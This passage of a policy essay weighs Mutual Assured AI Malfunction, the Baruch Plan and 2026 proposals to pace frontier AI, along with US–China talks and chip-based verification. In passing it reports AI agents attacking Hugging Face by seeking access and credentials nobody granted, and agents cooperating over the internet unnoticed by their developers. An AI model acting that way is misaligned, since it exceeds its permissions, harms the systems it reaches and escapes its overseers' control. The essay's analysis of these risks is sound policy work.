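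The survey also covered an earlier step in the argument, the emergence of power-seeking AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that such AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. The agents at Hugging Face arguably met a weak version of that description 17 years before that date, since they looked for access and credentials that nobody had given them. Whether they met a stronger version depends on whether power-seeking must be a lasting tendency or can be something a system does for a few days to pass a test.

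## The proposal to deter a rival's superintelligence by sabotage

AI systems that obeyed their owners perfectly could still cause a war, because a state that expected to lose the race permanently would have a reason to attack first. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep the peace. They argued that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that if all states expect this, none will make such a bid.

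### When a losing state would attack

A state that is falling behind does better by attacking its rival's AI project if

s × q × L > W.

Here L is how bad living under the rival's domination would be, q is the chance that the project leads to that domination if nobody stops it, s is the chance that an attack would prevent that domination, and W is how bad the consequences of attacking would be, including any war that follows.

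To use invented numbers, suppose a state counts domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and an attack as a loss of 20, and the attack has an even chance of working. The state should then attack if it puts the chance of domination above 40%. If an attack had only a 10% chance of working, the state should hold back even if it were certain that it would otherwise be dominated. The calculation doesn't assume that the AI escapes control, but the risk that it might gives other states a further reason to attack.

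Convincing leaders that the first superintelligence will rule the world raises their estimates of q and L. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. They can explain to leaders how powerful AI might become, which could make war more likely, or mostly keep quiet and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. Keeping quiet is also dangerous, because a government that learns the stakes late will have less time to think.

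In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging when states would be tempted to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

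One possible explanation is that a state with AGI would know what it had and might expect to win with few losses. A state without AGI has more to fear, but it would be acting on a forecast. The Americans who proposed preventive war in the 1940s also wanted to preserve a monopoly, in their case on nuclear weapons. Threats of sabotage are meant to stop a monopoly from forming, so they offer little protection once a state has one.

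### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that a state will not sit still while a rival builds superintelligence, because it is in danger whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. The recommendation is that governments should turn this impulse into an orderly system of threats, with steps that everyone understands:

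1. **Espionage** to find out what the rival is building.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as spoiling a training run.
3. **Open cyberattacks** on data centres or their power supply.
4. **Physical strikes** on data centres.
5. **Wider attacks** on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The early steps give the rival a chance to back down before the later ones are taken. For the system to be stable, each side must be able to see and damage the other's most advanced projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore want governments to discuss what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that a rival sees this as an escalation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds that countries that want the system to work should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

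The proposal's supporters and critics disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. General Orvil Anderson made a similar argument for preventive war against the Soviet Union. The self-defence argument is stronger if the rival really is about to gain complete power, but the attacker would have to judge this alone, in a hurry and with an interest in the answer.

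### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the situation the United States and the Soviet Union reached during the Cold War. Each would still have had enough nuclear weapons after a surprise attack to destroy the attacker, so neither could gain by striking first.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
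| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Damage to an AI project, with wider attacks later |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, such as fully automated AI research |
| Can the other side see the trigger? | Usually, because radar and satellites can detect missiles | Perhaps, through spies or inspectors |
| Timing | After the other side attacks | Before the other side's project succeeds |
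| Can the damaged side recover? | Not for a very long time, if at all | Often, by restoring saved models and rebuilding |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They think four are missing from AI sabotage: a clear red line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, because a state might be unable to retaliate after an AI attack, its sabotage might fail, and AI might escape control in a way that a missile in a silo cannot.

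Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison was only meant to help explain the idea. MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need retaliation. The victim also does not need to know who attacked, because the expectation that somebody will attack can deter a developer.

This deals with the point about identifying the attacker, but it also gives up what made nuclear deterrence fairly calm. A state with secure nuclear weapons can wait to see whether an alarm is real because it can still retaliate afterwards, whereas a state that relies on sabotage may lose its only chance by waiting. Mazarr makes much the same point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully.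 He and his co-authors had warned in 2025 of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to the general charge that MAIM is dangerous. They argue that most of the danger comes from the race itself, because governments that fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not anybody proposes rules for it. If so, MAIM should be compared with sabotage that has no rules. But a public doctrine could also make attacks more likely by leading governments to see a rival's data centres as legitimate targets.

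### Red lines that are hard to see

The supporters' main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this red line is at about the last point when anyone could react. A developer could go from ordinary automated programming to automated AI research with little warning, and might soon afterwards have a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. It could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step looked serious enough to justify an attack.

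An earlier line would be hard to define by particular abilities. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do. They can also make a model more capable after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. In 2026 OpenAI's staff, who had full access to their systems, took weeks to understand that their agents were cooperating over the internet.

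Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line but can get them only by credibly threatening to punish a crossing. To get inspections without this circularity, the state might have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail.

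Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example, Russian aircraft flying near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make those countries shoot one down, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew they never would.

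These examples are weaker than they look. It may be unclear how the United States would respond to an attack on its power grid, but the blackout would be obvious. With AI, governments may not know whether a rival has done what was forbidden. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats the difficulty of observing thresholds as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

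Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a harsher version of this proposal in 2023, when he wrote that countries in an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Drawing the line earlier would leave more room for error, but it would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and governments would have to agree to forgo them before they had seen the danger.

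### What sabotage could achieve

A developer whose training run goes wrong can restore an earlier saved version. Damaging the hardware would do more harm but is difficult to do thoroughly. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. AI chips in different buildings, with different designs and operators, would be harder to reach with one attack, and staff could switch off the power once they noticed the attack.

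Abecassis has also taken part in games where people play the governments of the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, hacking or even missiles stop AI development altogether in any game. A handful of games is weak evidence about a real conflict, but the results fit the technical reasons for expecting delay.

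Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day AI is easier to stop than this suggests. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. AI companies' security is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney adds that China could insert hidden faults into American models, or just claim to have done so. The American armed forces might then be afraid to use the models, in which case the American lead would not be decisive.

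Successful sabotage could also be dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack might be very risky, since American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe one. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In the calculation above, W would then be so large that they would not attack.

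Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack. If these losses are about equal, the state might as well keep building. The threat can deter it only if an attack would leave it worse off than giving in would, for instance by causing wider destruction, but wider destruction makes war more likely.

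Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose slower and safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. This is a sensible defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is more modest than the original claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

Delaney has estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal guesses, and they leave out the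 best case for deterrence, in which the threat alone is enough and China never has to attack.

Delaney also considers whether a joint slowdown forced by sabotage would be good, comparing it with an American race to superintelligence and with a nuclear war. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy has much less reason to accept that risk, especially if they fear nuclear war or Chinese influence over the future more than a mistake by an American company.

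### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and China has sought control of the island for decades. A blockade or an invasion could serve that aim and also cut off the supply of new chips to American AI companies. American export controls may make this more tempting, because the less China is allowed to buy from Taiwan's best factories, the less it loses if they stop production.

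Cutting off chips would be a slow way to stop a superintelligence, because existing data centres would keep running. So China would have to act well before an intelligence explosion, perhaps years before anyone could tell whether one was coming. A strong belief in the race argument could do the most damage here, by giving a government a reason to start a war over chips while the danger from AI was still only a forecast.

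A war over Taiwan could also begin for other reasons and then spread to AI. Delaney thinks attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan. Such ambiguity may discourage an attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it can also lead each side to misjudge the other.

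### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr returned to the subject in early 2026 with a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would make themselves harder to hurt by dispersing, hiding and protecting their AI infrastructure and by improving the security of everything else. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make American AI more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

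This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because that would block foreign spies and saboteurs. But weak security also helps criminals and terrorists, so companies would need defences that stopped those groups but let in the Chinese state, and nobody has shown how to build them.

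A state that believes its rival is about to become unbeatable will not be reassured to learn that the rival's data centres are resilient to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia, which has little advanced AI of its own, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Hiding data centres also makes it harder for others to see that nothing alarming is happening inside them.

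Mazarr thinks such a moment is unlikely to come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and its military benefits to take years. If he is right, there will be little reason for a sudden attack, and protecting data centres is sensible. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one within months, his promises of restraint would be hardest to rely on when they were most needed.

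Governments show little sign of having taken up MAIM. Its supporters urged the United States, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, to make clear which rival projects it would not accept. But Mazarr judged in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

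That is not a formal rejection, and governments could be preparing for sabotage without saying so. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that military hackers already plan attacks on it. The first steps of the ladder may therefore exist even if no government adopts the doctrine.

### AI in nuclear command

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war even if nobody were trying to stop a superintelligence. Armed forces could use it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit their orders. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, expect some gains in efficiency but warn of severe risks to nuclear decision-making. They also criticise the United States and China for saying so little about their own use of AI in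 these systems.

An AI system could cause a disaster without launching anything itself, by reporting an attack that was not happening to officers who had learned to trust it and had only minutes to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An officer in his position would find it harder to overrule an AI system that had been right about everything else and could give a fluent explanation for its warning.

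AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of these fears, which it notes have spread to the United Nations, the US Congress and US-China summits. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement rules out letting a machine launch missiles on its own, but it does not settle how much of a president's information may come from AI.

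The two paths to war could combine. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to military power, so an attack on it may look more threatening than the attacker intended. If a country's nuclear warning system relied on the same data centres as its AI research, an attempt to spoil a training run could look like the start of a nuclear attack. Governments that expect sabotage therefore have good reason to keep nuclear warning systems and AI research in separate data centres, whether or not they support MAIM.

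## Agreements to stop a race: the Baruch Plan and the proposals of 2026

Unlike sabotage, an agreement would let both sides slow down by choice, but each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on such proof for atomic energy. In 2026, the head of a leading AI company asked his industry to slow down, and the United States and China began official talks about the dangers of AI.

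### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee to work out what the United States should propose. Most of the committee's ideas came from five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. One of the consultants was Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos.

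The consultants considered leaving atomic plants under national control and sending inspectors, but concluded that this would fail. The same plant could supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to work out what its owners intended, and they might have good reason to mislead him.

Their report, published in March, instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and own every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as running small research reactors. A government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the agreement whatever it said the plant was for, so inspectors would have to find the plant but not judge the government's intentions.

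The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, everybody would know, and other countries would have their own plants and some time to respond.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. The permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto any action against themselves, and Baruch added a demand that no veto protect a country that broke the atomic agreement. Acheson thought the demand would only arouse suspicion, since punishing a great power would mean war however the Security Council voted.

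The order of the steps also favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining secrets only once the system of control was working. Before then, the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, would destroy any it had within three months of the treaty taking effect, and would pass laws to punish violators. Governments would discuss international controls separately, and the veto would stay. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test it had planned months before.

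At the end of December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote changed nothing. The talks continued for a few more years without result.

### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan, even one with better American terms. In August 1945 he had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he ran a closed society in which foreign inspectors and foreign-owned mines would have been hard to tolerate.

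Others blame the plan's terms. Most members of the United Nations were then friendly to the United States, so Stalin could expect the new Authority to be as well. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb yet, and the plan asked Stalin to give up the chance of getting one while the Americans kept theirs.

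The Soviet offer was no fairer. The United States still had very few bombs, and it would have lost little by destroying them, because its main advantage was its factories and the people who knew how to run them. It could soon have built more. The Soviet Union could have continued its own project in secret, as it was already doing. Each government was therefore asking the other to take the larger risk.

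A third explanation is that some of the plan's supporters never expected it to succeed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), find that fear of atomic weapons won broad support for radical ideas, but such support can be weak and cynical. An American official who expected the Soviets to refuse could safely back the plan and blame them afterwards. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy can harm such negotiations.

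Stalin's determination to have a bomb was probably the most important cause of the plan's failure, because it predated Baruch's proposal. But the American terms were so unattractive to him that his refusal is poor evidence of how he would have answered a fairer offer.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues respond more cautiously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They see good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They also doubt whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

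They therefore want the United States to prepare to pace AI development without yet committing to it. The government would decide in advance what level of automated research was too dangerous. If companies passed that level, the government would encourage them to move people and chips from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Spreading existing AI would also help address the shortfall argument, since society could catch up on using the models it has while building new ones more slowly.

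Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more certain in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

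He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the same access as employees, so that they can check its training and safety work and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
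3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

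### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei accepts both the race argument and the control argument. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that Chinese projects would run misalignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. He adds that even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

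He had told ChinaTalk something similar in 2025, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. Aschenbrenner had made the same suggestion a year earlier.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That lead could cover at most half of the two years he would like to have, and using all of it would leave the two countries level. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China.

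Amodei wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures for staying ahead: limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation (training a system on a better system's answers). Anthropic has also argued that democracies need to act soon to lock in their lead.

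Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he writes about China, he treats AI as an obedient weapon. The objection is not quite fair, because Amodei says that either outcome is possible and that both would be bad, so he can consistently worry about both. Bauschard is more convincing when he asks what kind of lead matters, since a country does not gain drones by having a model that scores higher on a mathematics test.

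*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, offers a sharper criticism. It describes a mathematical model of a leader and a follower by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the two, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. Under different conditions, both sides pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

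Amodei's plan assumes that last case, and his answer is to restrict China's chips. But according to The New Indian Express, the follower in the model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips doesn't make it more afraid. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing data on incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack might do more than another export rule to make Chinese officials cautious. But they would have to believe it, and they have reason to distrust safety warnings from a competitor that is lobbying for export rules.

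### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for American legislation. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants tests, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

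The limit would be a waiting period between training a new model and using it to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period.

If American companies lost the full 60 to 90 days with each generation of models and Chinese companies did not wait, a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to six generations. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. But the more AI contributes to research, the more the wait would slow it, so the rule would delay American companies most just when Amodei thinks it is most necessary.

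Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work can make the risks very small. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, waiting a few months between generations may only postpone the disaster.

### How companies and governments replied

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Evaluators can reveal that a company is cutting corners, but admitting them does not slow the company's development. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support, and Google then released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

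Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft warned against restricting models whose weights anyone can download.

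President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's second essay. He argued that large companies can afford the lawyers that complicated rules require, and that Amodei had little to say about controlling the officials who would enforce them. These concerns are good reasons to write the rules carefully, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary.

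On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero had thought Trump's earlier refusal ended the matter. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and these measures concern how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it, so a company can sign it whether it agrees with Amodei or Zuckerberg.

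The Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. According to CoinGape, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. Whatever Amodei's motives, the plan does ask China to accept limits while the United States tries to stay ahead, and the Baruch Plan presented the Soviet Union with a similar difficulty.

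### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, after Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, the United States announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new name does not mean that either government thinks today's systems are superintelligent in the usual sense.

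The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

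Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump spoke against global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer, because even a general who approves a list of targets without reading it has taken part in the decision.

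Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The warning channel is a small but sensible step. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company by accident, a quick message from Beijing might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the sender has to know what its systems have done, and OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced it.

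### Who takes the risk

The proposals of 1946 and 2026 differ most in what they ask of the country or company that is ahead.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal | Amodei's plan | US–China talks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | Countries without the bomb, by opening their mines and plants | The United States, by destroying its bombs | Anthropic, then other American companies | Both countries, by exchanging information |
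| What can outsiders check? | Mines and plants everywhere | Little at first | Company practices, through embedded evaluators | Nothing yet |
| What happens to a cheat? | Punishment that no country can veto | Trial under its own country's laws | Penalties under American law, if Congress acts; undecided for China | No announced penalty |
| Does the leader give up its lead? | Yes, at the end | It gives up its bombs but keeps its knowledge | No, it spends some of it | No |

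Baruch offered far more than anyone has offered in 2026. Under his plan, the United States would eventually have given up its monopoly on atomic weapons, while Amodei wants it to use part of its lead in AI and protect the rest. That makes his first steps easier to take, since they don't need China's consent and leave the United States ahead if China refuses. But they also give China little reason to slow down in return.

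Punishing a powerful country for cheating is as hard as it was in 1946. Neither the United States nor China would let the other put it on trial, and an attack on the cheating country's data centres could start a war. The realistic penalty is that the other side stops cooperating and starts racing again. This works if the cheating is discovered early and has gained the cheater little. The work of Abraham and colleagues suggests that it stops working near the end of a race, when one violation might be decisive. The honest side therefore needs to detect violations while they are still small.

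### What inspectors could see

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect from a distance. The New Indian Express concludes from this that governments ban activities they can detect.

It applies this to Amodei's proposals for China, which have four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei compares it to the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited the number of missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody outside a data centre can measure how fast its models are improving each other. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on training inputs such as computing power.

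Evaluators with access to a company's records could see much more than a satellite. But no country has shown that it would let a rival's experts into its best laboratories, where they could learn valuable secrets while checking for violations. Fist and colleagues want the United States to pay for research into verification technology that two countries could use without trusting each other. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and a stronger position in negotiations. China may see that as a reason to doubt American good faith.

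Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI might help to monitor agreements and that advanced AI could enable countries to make binding commitments. An AI inspector could in principle examine a laboratory and report only whether it had broken the rules, but both sides would first have to be sure that the inspector was trustworthy and that nobody had tampered with it.

The more established proposal is for governments to register the specialised chips used to train AI and monitor the data centres where companies install them. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of these chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by researchers at MIRI, proposes that countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Countries could build it before agreeing on whether to use it. The researchers eventually want to use it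 to halt frontier AI development until people know how to proceed safely, which might take decades.

The agenda rates the danger of losing control as low under such a halt and high under an American crash programme. It rates as moderate the danger that a halt would lock in a bad outcome, such as an oppressive regime. These ratings are judgements. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including which chips inspectors would need to monitor and how, so the switch is far from ready.

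### When fewer chips are enough

Better algorithms could defeat an agreement based on chips. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds every year. A system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Inspectors could find a building with 100,000 chips, but 400 might fit into an ordinary office.

This problem was less serious for the 1946 consultants, because no improvement in design would let anyone build an atomic bomb without uranium or plutonium. An AI agreement would have to lower its limit on chips repeatedly, and at some point the limit would cover computers that universities and hospitals use. Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, but this would be harder to enforce and would interfere more with ordinary science.

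A limit on chips would still be useful for some years. Researchers need large computers to test whether their ideas work on large models, so the limit would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. It would suit a pause of a few years for work on alignment much better than a ban meant to last for decades.

Countries could instead build advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested modelling such a project on Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States held most of the shares at first, so it could cooperate without giving up its lead. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War. An AI project that left out China would end the race among its members but could intensify the race between its members and China. A project that included China would be more like the Atomic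 Development Authority, and someone would have to decide who gave orders to the superintelligence it built.

### Sharing safety research

Rivals that cannot agree on limits may still agree to share ways of preventing accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States started fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar devices, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

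This kind of help requires little trust, because the giver benefits even if the receiver gives nothing back, and no inspector has to check how the receiver uses it. The same is true of sharing a method that stops AI agents from breaking out of their test environments. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a modest start.

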